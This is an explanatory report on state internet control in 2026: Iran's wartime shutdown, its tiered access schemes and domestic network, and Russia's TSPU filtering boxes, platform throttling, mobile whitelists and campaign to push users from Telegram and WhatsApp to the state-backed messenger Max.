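On February 28, the day the United States and Israel began their strikes, Iran closed the gateway again. Kentik charts in Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* (2026) show traffic at the three main operators dropping suddenly at about 07:06 UTC and again, to nearly zero, at 11:47. This time the domestic network kept running from the start. Phone calls and texts failed for several hours, and the authorities blocked incoming international calls.

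The closure was more complete than January's and far steadier. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent test packets to Iranian address blocks from late March to early April, and 96.9% of the blocks discarded them without replying. Ordinary firewalls may explain some of this. On March 18, Censys listed 9,873 machines, but only about 3,700 of them were still responding.

Most of the machines that stayed reachable behind the gateway belonged to infrastructure, such as the core of a mobile network, the state backbone and the gateway itself. Other machines that stayed reachable had never depended on the gateway. About 98% of the observed routes to the Iranian cloud company ArvanCloud ran through foreign networks. The company behind the video sites Aparat and Filimo had five of its fifteen address blocks with a British content-delivery network, and those five stayed reachable.

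### How long the shutdowns lasted

Reports give different lengths for both shutdowns because they use different start and end points. For January, Aceto and colleagues count to the first slight return of traffic on January 18 and get about ten days. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count to the larger recovery on January 25 and get 17 days, while IODA puts the loss of access to the global internet at nearly 20 days.

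According to all these accounts, the wartime shutdown ended on May 26. Filterwatch counts 88 days from February 28, including both the first and last day. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days from March 1, when 99.1% of the machines in the Censys data had stopped answering. They treat February 28 as a day of partial enforcement. February 28 is probably the better start date for users, since Kentik's traffic figures were close to zero by that afternoon.

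### The partial reopening

On May 26, a few fixed-line networks came back first, and mobile operators followed about four hours later. The share of address blocks responding to Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's probes rose from about 2% to 10.5%, although BGP coverage barely changed. That percentage is a loose lower bound because they tested only one address in each block.

Estimates of the recovery differed widely. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) reports that some monitoring services put network capacity at 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik put traffic at about 60% of its level before January 8. Both could be correct, since a phone can be reachable while exchanging very little data.

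Kentik's measure rose from about 39% early on May 27 to 60% on May 29. It was still near 60% on June 8, and charts from June 17 and 24 showed a plateau. Filterwatch concludes that the state opened the gateways enough to register on automated monitors while deliberately restricting bandwidth. Behzad Akbari, the gateway company's chief executive, instead said that restoring traffic after such a long disruption takes several days. His explanation fits the first week better than it fits a plateau that lasted into the fourth.

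Government spokesperson Fatemeh Mohajerani later admitted that some agencies were "occasionally compelled to reduce internet connectivity speed" because of wartime conditions, according to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026). This supports the claim that the throttling was deliberate, but not the claim that the state meant to fool monitors. Some traffic may also be missing because services remained blocked and businesses never came back.

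According to Filterwatch, Iran's communications minister said on May 26 that the country had begun restoring internet access to its pre-January state, but in July the government increased penalties for online activity and strengthened central control over the internet. On November 6, 2026, Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* quoted Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, head of the National Cyberspace Center, as saying that restrictions would continue in order to stop the United States and Israel from influencing public opinion. He called the policy a restriction, not a complete shutdown.

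### The National Information Network

Iran can sustain a long closure because it has built a National Information Network, a domestic network whose services don't depend on connections across the border. Soon after the February cut, the Tasnim news agency and others published a list of "essential websites" on this network, including search engines, maps, video platforms, messaging apps, app stores and government portals. By late April, IODA found that people could also use Google Search through the domestic network, though the results led only to domestic content.

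The domestic network lets the state block foreign platforms while keeping local services running. Aghamiri says that banking, ride-hailing and messaging remain fully operational when the outside connection is off. A ten-year strategy that the authorities approved in February 2026 requires the communications ministry to build the ability to separate the domestic network from the outside world.

The network is less robust than that suggests. Aghamiri concedes that it has not reached its target and lags in some areas. In March, the health ministry told patients that care would continue if electronic prescriptions failed. On June 22, a power failure at one of the gateway company's data centres disrupted two domestic messaging apps nationwide.

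Isolation didn't keep attackers out either. In the first hours of the war, hackers reportedly took two state-linked news agencies offline and used a prayer-times app with over 30 million installs to send messages urging soldiers to surrender. When several banks' online services failed from June 13, after the reopening, supporters of isolation blamed the global internet. The communications ministry rejected the claim, and the authorities have published no technical report that would settle it.

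### Who got through, and at what price

The most privileged users have "white SIMs", mobile lines that the state exempts from the block. Operators can apply the exemption to individuals because their subscriber databases link each line to an identity. In March, Mohajerani confirmed that the government was giving access to people "who can better deliver the message".

ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) followed 97 verified X accounts based in Iran. During the January shutdown, 64 continued to post, mostly journalists, academics and media outlets linked to the state. From February 28 to April 23, 90 accounts published 40,591 posts, and the active accounts now included parliamentary figures, military channels and obscure supporters. One of the politicians had publicly criticised internet filtering. ASL19 drew its sample from a website that tracks accounts which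 stay online during shutdowns, so the study can show how some Iranians used their access but not how many had it.

Businesses could apply for Internet Pro if they verified their identity in government systems and held a business licence. When reports of the scheme first appeared in late February, the SIM card cost 2,178,000 tomans. Data cost another 8,000 tomans per gigabyte, or 40,000 on sites that Iran normally blocks. The first offer was limited to 500 users. Filterwatch found little enforcement of the rule that the service was for business use, so in practice anyone with a licence and enough money could get it.

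The advertising promised no filtering, but *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) found that users could reach only a narrow set of services. Payande relied on ten interviews, so he may have described only one version of a product that varied between operators and over time. A separate pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce checked identities in person, gave each applicant a fixed internet address and required a written promise not to "misuse" the connection. The fixed address would make it easy to trace any misuse to the person who signed.

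Everyone else had to turn to the black market for access. About 82% of Iranian users rely on VPNs, which carry traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server abroad, according to a business association that Payande cites. Most VPNs were useless at the start of the January shutdown, and connections were sporadic and short-lived during the war. From the second week of the war, sellers offered custom connection profiles at 4 to 7 million rials (400,000 to 700,000 tomans) per gigabyte, compared with about 100,000 rials before. The black-market price was 10 to 17 times what Internet Pro charged for blocked sites.

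Some of this access may have leaked from the official system. Payande suspects the profiles ran through a few controlled gateways. In early March, Telegram channels that sell VPNs also advertised dial codes for a privileged service inside the mobile operator MCI, at 40,000 tomans per gigabyte. The codes stopped working after the exposure, but Filterwatch's sources say the service continued with new ones.

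### Data centres

By late June 2026, Iran was extending identity checks from phone users to server customers. Data centres still had unstable foreign connections a month after the reopening. Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that the authorities made stable access conditional on authenticating customers and accepting different levels of access. Citing the Iranian technology site Digiato, it adds that the authorities intended to record who bought each server, which services the buyer used and from which addresses.

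It is unclear how much of this had taken effect, because Filterwatch describes the checks as compulsory in one passage and as a possible future framework in another. The checks are probably aimed at people who use servers with good foreign connections to relay traffic for those without one. A register of buyers would let the authorities find whoever runs such a server. Ordinary online shops and hosting firms use the same data centres, so they must also identify themselves or accept a bad connection.

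### Costs and effects

The fact-checking group Factnameh estimated that the wartime shutdown cost Iran's economy about $40 million a day, according to IODA. Over 88 days that would be about $3.5 billion. VOA reports that officials acknowledged similar direct losses, in the tens of millions of dollars a day, and said that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks, less than a quarter of the shutdown's length. In 2022 the authorities had held costs down by cutting mainly mobile networks, and only at night, for roughly 100 hours in all.

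A national survey suggests that the public disliked the restrictions. Only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep them as they were, and 47.5% reported harm to businesses or lost income. The president's executive deputy published the survey to defend the reopening, so the government had an interest in the result, though the margin is large.

It is much harder to tell whether the January shutdown helped to end the protests, because it began on the same night as a mass killing. The authorities acknowledge more than 3,000 deaths in the unrest, and unconfirmed reports put the toll in the tens of thousands. Fear alone could explain why the streets emptied. Students were protesting again by February 20, when the internet was partly back but regional cuts continued. It is clearer that the shutdown limited what the rest of the world could learn about the crackdown while it was happening.

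### Starlink

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, bypasses the national gateway because a user's dish connects directly to a satellite, so Iran has to target the dishes or their signals. In *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, Prakash (2026) writes that using Starlink carries a prison sentence of up to two years and that the government searched for dishes on homes in Tehran. She also cites reports from internet rights groups that the government used military-grade mobile jammers in January.

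Aghamiri later claimed that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals during the January protests. The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests* notes that this was the first time an Iranian official had discussed such a capability and that Aghamiri did not say what technology Iran used. The claim is probably too broad. Cybernews' *Iran claims it knocked Starlink offline, warns satellites are now military targets* (2026) cites a Reuters report of January 13 that the service still worked in some places. Mobile jammers could cause a partial outage like this, since each one affects a limited area.

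Even without jamming, Starlink could not have replaced the gateway for most people. Less than 1% of the population could reportedly use it in January. According to Payande, equipment that sold for about $550 in neighbouring countries cost as much as $2,000 in Iran during the war. In November, Aghamiri announced that Iran had started a project to develop its own satellite internet.

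## How does a state slow down or filter one platform?

To slow Twitter without slowing the banks, a state needs equipment that can tell one service's traffic from another's, because closing a gateway stops almost everything that crosses the border. Iran can install that equipment at its gateway. Russia has thousands of private providers and no dominant border network, so the state put its filters inside the providers' networks and kept control of them.

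A filter close to the user also catches traffic that never reaches the border. In *Throttling Twitter* (2021), Xue, Ramesh and colleagues opened a connection carrying Twitter's name between two machines in Russia, and the filters slowed it just as they slowed connections to foreign servers.

### Lists that providers applied themselves

From 2012, Roskomnadzor kept a registry of banned sites, which each provider had to block but could choose how. ACF's *Access Denied* (2026), a report by the opposition group that Alexei Navalny founded, describes Revizor, a system of sensors that began checking in 2015 whether banned sites still opened. If one did, the provider received an automatic fine.

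Even so, providers applied the list unevenly. In *TSPU*, Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 10,000 domains that Roskomnadzor had added to the registry since the start of the year. One provider's own system blocked 1,302 of them and another's blocked 3,943. The state's new filtering equipment blocked the same 9,655 domains on all three networks they tested.

The old method was also clumsy. When Roskomnadzor tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it blacklisted millions of addresses belonging to cloud companies such as Amazon. The blocks disrupted the PlayStation Network and the Microsoft Store, but Telegram kept working. The "sovereign internet" law followed in 2019. According to Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*, the mass installation of state filters began in 2020 and finished by 2023.

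### Who runs the boxes

The filters are called TSPU, from the Russian for "technical means of countering threats". Roskomnadzor supplies them for free, and its technical arm, the General Radio Frequency Center, manages them. The internet provider supplies space, power and remote access, but cannot switch the equipment off.

Roskomnadzor can therefore change the rules on the TSPU boxes without asking providers to do anything or adding the target to the registry. Twitter's domains were not on the registry when the slowdown began in 2021, and Re: Russia notes that TSPU restrictions don't appear in any public register.

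Russia's network had no natural chokepoint for slowing or filtering a single platform, so the state built one from devices that are installed in many places but run by one operator.

### How a box recognises a service

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message normally includes the name of the website in readable form, in a field called the Server Name Indication. A TSPU box finds that field, compares the name with its list and applies the rule for that name.

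In their 2022 study, Xue and colleagues identified two other triggers, the server's IP address and a byte pattern that marks QUIC, a newer protocol for encrypted web traffic. The boxes were blocking QUIC regardless of the website.

For most banned domains, the box then rewrites the server's reply as an instruction to close the connection. For a few, including Google Play, it lets five to eight more packets through and drops the rest. To throttle a service, it drops only the packets that exceed a speed limit.

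The boxes act only on connections started inside Russia. This makes them hard to study from abroad, because a researcher who connects to a Russian server will usually see no interference.

### The throttling of Twitter

On March 10, 2021, Roskomnadzor announced that it was slowing Twitter on all mobile devices and half of desktop ones. Roskomnadzor said it did this because about 3,168 tweets with illegal content were still online, according to Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021). Amendments passed the month before had allowed throttling.

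Xue and colleagues began measuring within hours. They had eight connections in Russia, four mobile and four fixed, and seven were throttled. On the eighth, they recorded the download of a 383 KB image from Twitter. They then replayed the recording between the throttled connections and a server at their university, unconnected to Twitter. The speed settled between 130 and 150 kilobits per second (kbps). As a control, they replayed the recording with every bit inverted, which kept its size but removed Twitter's name, and the throttling disappeared.

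A copy of Twitter traffic bound for a university was slowed, but a scrambled version of the same copy was not, which rules out most innocent explanations, such as congestion or a fault at Twitter. The researchers also tested the 100,000 most popular domains and found that only two, both Twitter's, triggered throttling, while nearly 600 were blocked outright. A public website that compared download speeds from Twitter and elsewhere recorded 34,016 slow results from 401 Russian networks by May 19.

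Twitter removed 91% of the content Roskomnadzor had listed. On May 17, the regulator lifted the throttling on fixed lines but kept it on mobile. Xue and colleagues treat Twitter's compliance as proof that throttling works. But Roskomnadzor had also fined Twitter 8.9 million rubles and threatened to block it completely from May 15, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the throttling.

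Russia throttled Twitter again on February 26, 2022, two days after invading Ukraine, this time to between 600 and 700 bytes per second. OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) found that by March 4, providers had switched to blocking Twitter.

The table compares these limits with an ordinary connection, assumed to run at 20 megabits per second. A byte is eight bits, so the 383 KB image is 3,064 kilobits, which takes about 22 seconds at 140 kbps. The one-minute video needs 2 megabits for each second, or 15 MB in all.

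| | Ordinary connection (20 Mbps) | 2021 limit (140 kbps) | 2022 limit (650 bytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 383 KB photo | 0.15 seconds | 22 seconds | 10 minutes |
| One-minute video | 6 seconds | 14 minutes | 6.4 hours |

In 2021 a patient user could still read Twitter and wait for the pictures. The 2022 limit was a block in all but name.

### How far the boxes had spread by 2022

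Xue and colleagues counted TSPU boxes from outside Russia by testing how they handle fragments, the pieces into which a sender can split a packet. A TSPU box accepts up to 45 fragments of one packet and discards them all if there are more. Few other devices have that limit. In a sample of a million American machines, only about 0.7% behaved similarly. If a Russian machine answered a packet sent in 45 fragments but not one sent in 46, there was probably a TSPU box on the path.

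Of the 4,005,138 Russian endpoints tested in April 2022, 1,013,600 (about 25%) behaved like this, spread across 650 networks. In over 69% of cases, the box was within two network steps of the endpoint. The true share was likely higher, because the method misses boxes that receive only outgoing traffic and boxes placed where Roskomnadzor recommends, behind the equipment that lets many homes share one address.

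The boxes were also reliable. Out of 20,000 attempts with each type of trigger, fewer than 0.3% got through on two networks, which had more than one box on the route. On the third network, which had only one box on the route, up to 2.2% got through.

These are historical figures. ACF relays a statement by Roskomnadzor that all connection nodes at major providers have had TSPU since August 2023.

### The 16-kilobyte limit

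A newer technique limits how much data users can load, rather than how fast they can load it. Writing for Cloudflare in June 2025, Tremante and Starzak reported in *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* that Russian users could load only the first 16 KB of any file from a site behind Cloudflare. The photo in the example above would stop loading after about 4%.

Cloudflare saw heavy packet loss on traffic to its Russian data centres, but a large accidental failure could also cause that. Stronger evidence of deliberate interference was a jump in connections that broke off just after data began to flow, at about the point where 16 KB would have passed. Tremante and Starzak name five providers that imposed the limit, including Rostelecom and MTS, and say the interference happened close to users. They attribute it to the providers and do not mention TSPU. The same unusual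 limit appeared at several providers at once, which suggests central control, as it did with Twitter, but Cloudflare's data doesn't prove it.

The limit depends on where a website is hosted. ACF describes connections freezing after 15 to 20 KB at other foreign hosting companies, including Hetzner, DigitalOcean and Amazon's cloud, and says its own staff saw this too. The limit is probably aimed at anti-censorship tools that run on rented servers, but it also affects any shop or newspaper that uses the same hosting company.

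### YouTube and the national DNS

Russia began slowing YouTube in 2024. According to ACF, the authorities later blocked the addresses that deliver its video streams, so the slowdown became a block, as Twitter's had. Surveys by the Levada Centre, a Russian pollster, found that VPN use was about 25% until 2024 and 36% at the beginning of 2025. Re: Russia links this rise to the campaign against YouTube. It adds that after each restriction on a big platform, the number of users first fell sharply, then stabilised or even grew again.

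In February 2026 YouTube also disappeared from Russia's national DNS, the state-run directory of internet names that the 2019 law requires providers to use. Re: Russia reports that at least 13 services lost their entries, including Facebook and WhatsApp.

The removal had little practical effect. Mediazona's *Behind the curtain. A comprehensive guide to Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026) checked the directory against 10,000 popular domains and found that the state was already blocking most of the missing ones by other means. Foreign DNS servers also still worked in Russia, though a user who got YouTube's address from one would still have to get past the TSPU boxes. The directory is therefore a second barrier that would matter more if Roskomnadzor blocked the foreign servers or if the boxes failed.

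### Why throttling is easy to deny

Throttling is harder to detect than blocking, because a throttled site still works, though badly, while a blocked one fails every time, often with the same error. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) lists the symptoms of throttling as lost packets, uneven timing and delay, all of which ordinary congestion also produces. In 2021 the main projects that monitor censorship tested for blocking but were not yet equipped to detect throttling.

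Russia did not use this advantage against Twitter, since Roskomnadzor, the regulator, announced the throttling itself. Roskomnadzor claimed to be slowing only audio, video and images, but Xue and colleagues found that it also slowed a domain holding code that Twitter needs to function. When Russian government websites went down at the same time, the state-controlled operator Rostelecom blamed a failure in a data centre. Access Now, a digital-rights group, says Russian civil society distrusted that explanation. Cloudflare, by contrast, had received no explanation from the government in 2025.

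Blocks are also becoming harder to attribute. Filters used to show users a page that often named the equipment's manufacturer. *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities* (Xue, Huremagic and colleagues, 2025) cites data showing that blocking with these labelled pages has fallen by more than 85% in six years. Manufacturers had faced lawsuits and bad publicity, and filters can't insert a page into an encrypted connection.

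### Where it fails, and whom else it hits

The first rule against Twitter made the boxes slow any domain containing "t.co", Twitter's address for short links. The domains microsoft.com and reddit.com contain those four characters, so the boxes slowed them too. Roskomnadzor fixed the rule after about a day. A looser rule for names ending in "twitter.com" lasted until April 2 and would have slowed the unrelated site throttletwitter.com.

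The boxes can also break the network they sit in. In March 2021 the provider OBIT had to route traffic around them to recover from an outage, and the throttling on its network stopped for about two days.

Capacity is a more lasting weakness, since a box has to examine traffic as fast as users generate it. Russia's boxes could handle 382 terabits per second in 2025, according to a government plan reported by the newspaper Kommersant. Re: Russia points out that this is almost three times the declared capacity of the leading operators, but industry sources said in March 2026 that the system could not always keep up. An overloaded box can switch to a bypass mode that lets all traffic through, and blocked services such as WhatsApp then briefly work again. The government plans to reach 954 terabits per second by 2030, at a cost of about $186 million.

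### Mobile whitelists

Since the summer of 2025, Russian authorities have regularly shut off mobile internet across whole regions, citing Ukrainian drones. In September 2025 the government introduced a list of services that should keep working during these shutdowns. The initial list had 57 websites, including the state services portal, large banks, the search company Yandex, online marketplaces, the state news agency RIA Novosti and the state-backed messaging app Max.

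Like Iran's domestic network, a whitelist makes shutdowns easier to sustain, because fewer people have an urgent reason to complain if payments and taxis keep working. A teenager in Bryansk, near the Ukrainian border, told Mediazona that by September there was almost no connection and most shops had stopped taking cards. But the whitelist can only help where base stations still carry data, and in Moscow in March 2026, the FSB gave operators lists of particular stations to disable.

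The whitelist also lets the state pressure companies that want to be on it. In February 2026 the business outlet RBC reported that the FSB had demanded that several major banks install SORM, the equipment that gives security services access to communications. The FSB argued that the banks' apms made them "organisers of the distribution of information", a legal category whose members must install SORM. According to Mediazona's summary of the report, banks that failed to comply were left off the whitelist. A bank that refuses therefore risks leaving its customers unable to pay during a shutdown while a rival's customers still can.

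The digital ministry used the same threat a month later. It told more than twenty internet companies to block VPN users by April 15 or risk losing their place on the list. The measure adds another layer of filtering, which private websites run at their own expense.

### Penalties for providers

Large operators and the exchange points where networks meet must install TSPU. An operator that carries up to 10 gigabits per second can avoid this only by sending its traffic through a bigger operator that already has TSPU. In Tyumen, a city in Siberia, Xue and colleagues traced the traffic of four small providers through a single TSPU location inside Rostelecom.

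The provider remains liable for traffic that bypasses the TSPU equipment, even though it does not control that equipment. In March 2026 Mediazona found that magistrates' courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun convicting providers for this. In these cases, a Roskomnadzor monitoring centre tried to open a blocked site, usually YouTube, over the provider's network. If the site opened and the TSPU equipment had no record of the connection, the centre drew up a report. Courts convicted and fined the provider in every case with a recorded verdict.

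The reason the traffic missed the boxes is unknown. Some providers may have wanted to keep their customers happy, and others may have made mistakes. Given the reports of overloading, a box in bypass mode may also have let the traffic through without recording it, in which case the court would be punishing the provider for a failure of the state's equipment.

### Exported filtering systems

In 2022 Xue and colleagues warned that other countries with many private providers could copy TSPU. The best-documented exports of filtering technology so far are Chinese. In September 2025, rights groups and news organisations published findings from a leak of more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a company with ties to Fang Binxing, who led the design of China's national firewall. InterSecLab's *The Internet Coup* (2025) identifies Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar among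 Geedge's customers. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) concludes that Pakistan built the first version of its national filter with equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian firm, and later replaced it with Geedge's technology.

A supplier's own files are good evidence of what it built and whom it served, but weaker evidence of how customers used its products. A customer may never turn on a feature, and an installation record doesn't show whose traffic the government chose to slow or read. The leak is also no evidence that Russia has exported TSPU.

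Measurements from outside a country could help show whether its filters run the same software as another country's. Xue and colleagues' 2025 method sends filters 20 to 40 sequences of unusual packets, such as overlapping fragments, which technical standards let each manufacturer handle in its own way. The pattern of what gets blocked is a fingerprint of the product, and it stays much the same for years. The researchers identified Iran's national firewall and a common commercial product, FortiGate, and found several different fingerprints inside some national systems. If filters in Pakistan and Myanmar had the same fingerprint, they would probably be running the same software, whatever either government said about its supplier.

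## How do states gain control over messaging services?

A state can use filters to slow or stop WhatsApp but not to read its messages, and because of end-to-end encryption, the company has no readable messages to hand over either. To get the contents, a state has to make the company change its service, find a copy stored somewhere less secure, or move people to a service whose operator can read their messages.

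Some popular services are easier targets than their reputation suggests. Corelli (2026) notes in *Telegram Outages Spike in Kremlin’s Push for Digital Control* that Telegram encrypts only its "secret" chats end to end and keeps the rest on its own servers. Backups are another weak point, because an end-to-end encrypted message may also be stored in a backup whose keys the company holds.

Governments have six main levers over messaging, and Russia has used all of them in some form.

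| Lever | Whose help the state needs | What the state gains | The usual way round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration and data-storage duties | The messaging company | An office to fine and servers to search | The company stays abroad |
| Demands for keys or access | The messaging company | Message contents | The company refuses or withdraws the feature |
| App-store removal | Apple or Google | Fewer new users | Copies already on phones |
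| Blocking calls | Whoever runs the filters | A less useful rival to domestic apps | Text messages or a VPN |
| Blocking the whole service | Whoever runs the filters | Pressure on the company and its users | A VPN |
| Promoting a domestic app | Its maker, schools, employers and phone sellers | Messages on servers within its reach | A second phone |

In Russia, app-store removals have mainly affected VPNs. According to Mediazona, Apple has complied with Roskomnadzor's demands to remove VPN apps almost every month. By April 2026 the Apple Censorship project had recorded 761 censored apps in the store category that includes VPNs. Apple said in 2024 that if it refused lawful orders, it might no longer be able to run an app store in the country. Removing VPNs takes away the tool people need to reach WhatsApp or Telegram once the state blocks them.

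### Keys and SORM

A 2016 Russian law required internet companies to give the government their encryption keys. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) recounts that Roskomnadzor used the law to obtain a court ruling against Telegram in 2018. The resulting block failed because Telegram kept changing its addresses. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in 2020, saying that Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, had agreed to cooperate against terrorism and extremism.

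It is unclear what that cooperation involved. Corelli cites the investigative outlet Important Stories, which reported in 2025 that the people who maintain Telegram's servers also operate secret Russian surveillance systems. If that is right, the state might be able to read ordinary Telegram chats without receiving a key. But in 2026 the official newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta accused Telegram of being the main tool of NATO's intelligence services, which would be odd if the FSB could already read everything on it.

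The FSB gets much of its access to other communications through SORM. This system requires telecoms operators, and increasingly other digital services, to store the contents and metadata (who contacted whom, and when) of communications for years, and to give them to the FSB and other agencies on demand. A phone company can supply ordinary text messages in readable form, but for WhatsApp messages it can supply only encrypted data and a record of the connection. SORM is therefore much more useful to the FSB if people use a messenger that keeps readable messages on Russian servers.

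### Blocking calls, then whole services

Roskomnadzor blocked Signal, a secure messenger with a fairly small Russian audience, in August 2024. A year later it began blocking voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, but not text messages. A filter can distinguish calls from texts without decrypting them, because a call produces a steady stream of packets and a text produces a short burst. The authorities said they were fighting phone scams and the recruitment of Russians for sabotage.

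Mediazona reports that by October 2025 the regulator was fully restricting both services in southern regions. It throttled WhatsApp nationwide from late November and said in December that it was ready to block the service completely. Antena 3's *Rusia a început să închidă aplicația Telegram* says WhatsApp had almost stopped working in Russia by January 2026. But Corelli cites users who began complaining on February 21 that they could not send files, which suggests some could still send text. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, accused the government of trying to deprive more than 100 million people of private communication.

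On February 10, Roskomnadzor announced tighter restrictions on Telegram, which made users' connections slow or fail. The agency said Telegram was not protecting personal data or taking real measures against fraud and terrorism, and offered to lift the restrictions if Telegram complied with the law. According to iGuides' *Roskomnadzor confirmed the blocking of Telegram and said when it will be lifted*, the law requires Telegram to store Russians' data in Russia, open a local office, suppress fraud and extremism, and quickly delete whatever state bodies want removed. Roskomnadzor was thus using throttling to enforce the registration and storage duties that Telegram had been able to ignore from abroad.

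A Moscow court fined Telegram 10.8 million rubles (about $140,000) the next day, with six more cases pending, according to CPJ's *Russia’s Telegram throttling another step toward total information control* (2026). Later that month, two newspapers, citing FSB materials, reported a criminal case against Durov for aiding terrorism. Durov said the state was trying to force people onto an app "built for surveillance and political censorship".

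UNN's *Russia to completely block Telegram from April 1, 2026* relayed Russian media reports that a full block on mobile and fixed networks would begin on April 1. Telegram was already failing intermittently across much of the country by mid-March, and more big outages followed later that month. It isn't clear how much changed on April 1. By September, Infobae's *El Gobierno ruso presiona a la ciudadanía para utilizar la aplicación Max* (2026), relaying The Guardian, described Russia as having banned both apps. Parts of the state kept using Telegram. When the state broadcaster Vesti published Lavrentyeva (2026), *Since the start of November Telegram has blocked over 707,000 groups and channels*, on November 9, the page invited readers to follow Vesti on Telegram.

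### What Max requires

VK, the Russian company behind the social network VKontakte, launched the messenger Max in March 2025. VK's head, Vladimir Kiriyenko, is the son of a deputy head of Russia's presidential administration. Max combines messages and calls with payments, state services and digital identity documents. It is modeled most closely on China's WeChat.

Max is not officially compulsory, but Russians find it increasingly hard to avoid. Sellers have had to preinstall it on phones and tablets since September 2025. Schools and universities had to move their communications to it. A law passed in December 2025 requires managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow to communicate with residents through it. A student in St Petersburg told The Guardian that he installed Max because he would need a QR code from it to enter university buildings. Some people reported that they could not log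 in to the state services portal without it.

Max also has technical advantages over its rivals. It is on the whitelist of services that stay available during mobile internet shutdowns. Since August 2026, the four largest mobile operators have not counted data used by its core features against customers' allowances, according to UA.News' *Russia claimed to have attracted 140 million users*. The antitrust authority has opened a case against Apple for failing to preinstall Max and a Russian app store.

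Max originally required a Russian or Belarusian phone number to register. Buying a new Russian SIM card involves an identity check, so an account can normally be traced to a named person. Max has since opened registration to numbers from about 40 countries that Russia considers friendly.

### What Max can see

*Don't Trust the Super-App* (Priyanka, Ortwein and colleagues, 2026) found that Max encrypts the connection between the phone and its servers. The claim in Newstream's *Konec soukromí?*, relaying AFP, that Max has no encryption is therefore literally wrong, but the company can still read the messages. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, a Russian digital-rights group, says Max's privacy policy also provides for giving data directly to the FSB, the interior ministry, the tax service and the central bank on request.

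Priyanka and colleagues examined a further risk involving mini-apps, small services from banks, clinics and government bodies that run inside Max. The researchers used 90 of these on test phones and recorded what Max did. They found that Max could take screenshots of a mini-app, read and change its stored data, insert code into it, handle its network traffic and control its login tokens, which could let Max impersonate the user. In the researchers' own trials, one screenshot method worked 31 times out of 35, and they captured a login form while somebody was typing in it.

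The researchers triggered those screenshots themselves and found no evidence that Max takes them in normal use. They also argue that every super-app has these powers by design, because Android treats the app and everything inside it as one program. Roya Ensafi, who led the study, told The Guardian that Max cannot access Telegram or WhatsApp on the same phone. Keeping messages in readable form on VK's servers threatens the privacy of ordinary chats more than the screenshots do.

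The evidence that Max checks for VPNs is stronger. An analysis published on the Russian technology forum Habr in March 2026 found that the Android version tested whether the phone could reach Telegram, WhatsApp and other domains, looked up the phone's real internet address and reported whether a VPN was on. Max's press service denied the allegations and said the app needed the address for voice calls. Mediazona calls this misleading, because the calling technology does not need a separate lookup and most of the tested domains had nothing to do with calls. The digital ministry later sent internet companies a manual recommending the same methods for detecting VPN users.

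### Whether users moved

In February 2026, Telegram had 95.7 million monthly users in Russia, WhatsApp 80.3 million and Max 77.5 million, according to Human Rights Watch. By October, VK claimed that Max had 109 million monthly users, 90 million of whom used it daily.

Installations of Max rose when its rivals stopped working. Priyanka and colleagues found that installs from Google's app store averaged about 823,000 a day in mid-August 2025, just after the call restrictions, and peaked near 2.9 million in late March 2026, during the Telegram outages. The timing doesn't show how much of this was due to the blocks and how much to direct pressure, because schools began moving their chats to Max that August and state employees faced a similar push in March.

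People who install Max don't necessarily stop using other messaging services. Between January and February 2026, WhatsApp lost 9 million users, about 10%, while Telegram lost only 280,000, or 0.3%, in the month when Russia began throttling it. Durov claimed in April that 50 million Russians had joined a "digital resistance" that uses VPNs and similar tools to reach Telegram, according to Cointelegraph's *Telegram è stato scaricato oltre 50M di volte in Iran*. That would be about half of Telegram's February audience, but Durov has an interest in giving a high number.

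The Guardian reported that Max became Russia's most-used messenger in the summer of 2026, although few of its public channels had audiences comparable to those of Telegram's largest channels. Many Russians seem to have added Max for school, work and dealing with the state while keeping Telegram for news.

### Soldiers and officials

The strongest resistance inside the Russian system came from people who depended on Telegram. Pro-war correspondents whom Corelli cites said that soldiers used it for orders, medical help and evacuations, and that volunteers used it to collect money for the front. They warned that a full block could cut donations by 70 to 80%. Some members of parliament considered asking the digital ministry to explain the restrictions.

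Mediazona confirmed in February that units fighting in Ukraine had instructions not to use Max because it wasn't secure enough. The state was telling schoolchildren to use the same app, though a school has less to fear from foreign hackers than an army at war does.

Officials had a different worry. The journalist Farida Rustamova's outlet Faridaily interviewed about a dozen officials and state-company employees, one of whom said that everyone in those circles regarded installing Max as handing the phone to the FSB. The interviewees described colleagues buying separate SIM cards and "clean" phones just for the app. In September, a member of the Kremlin's inner circle told The Guardian that he and several friends had done the same, and that nobody in politics really used Max.

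### The case for the restrictions

Russia's official reasons have some basis in fact. AFP reports that Ukraine uses Telegram to recruit Russians for sabotage attacks. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, drawing on FSB materials, claimed that more than 153,000 crimes since 2022 had involved Telegram, including 33,000 of a "sabotage, terrorist, and extremist nature", such as arson attacks on military recruitment offices.

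Those numbers come from the agency that wants more control, and Russian law defines extremism broadly. Even if the numbers are accurate, they don't show how many of the crimes a block would have prevented, since recruiters and scammers can move to another service or use a VPN as easily as anyone else.

Telegram also removes some of this material. Lavrentyeva reports that Telegram blocked 707,970 groups and channels in roughly the first eight days of November 2026, including 2,963 that it linked to terrorism. These are the company's own figures and don't include what it missed, but they weaken Roskomnadzor's claim that Telegram takes no real measures.

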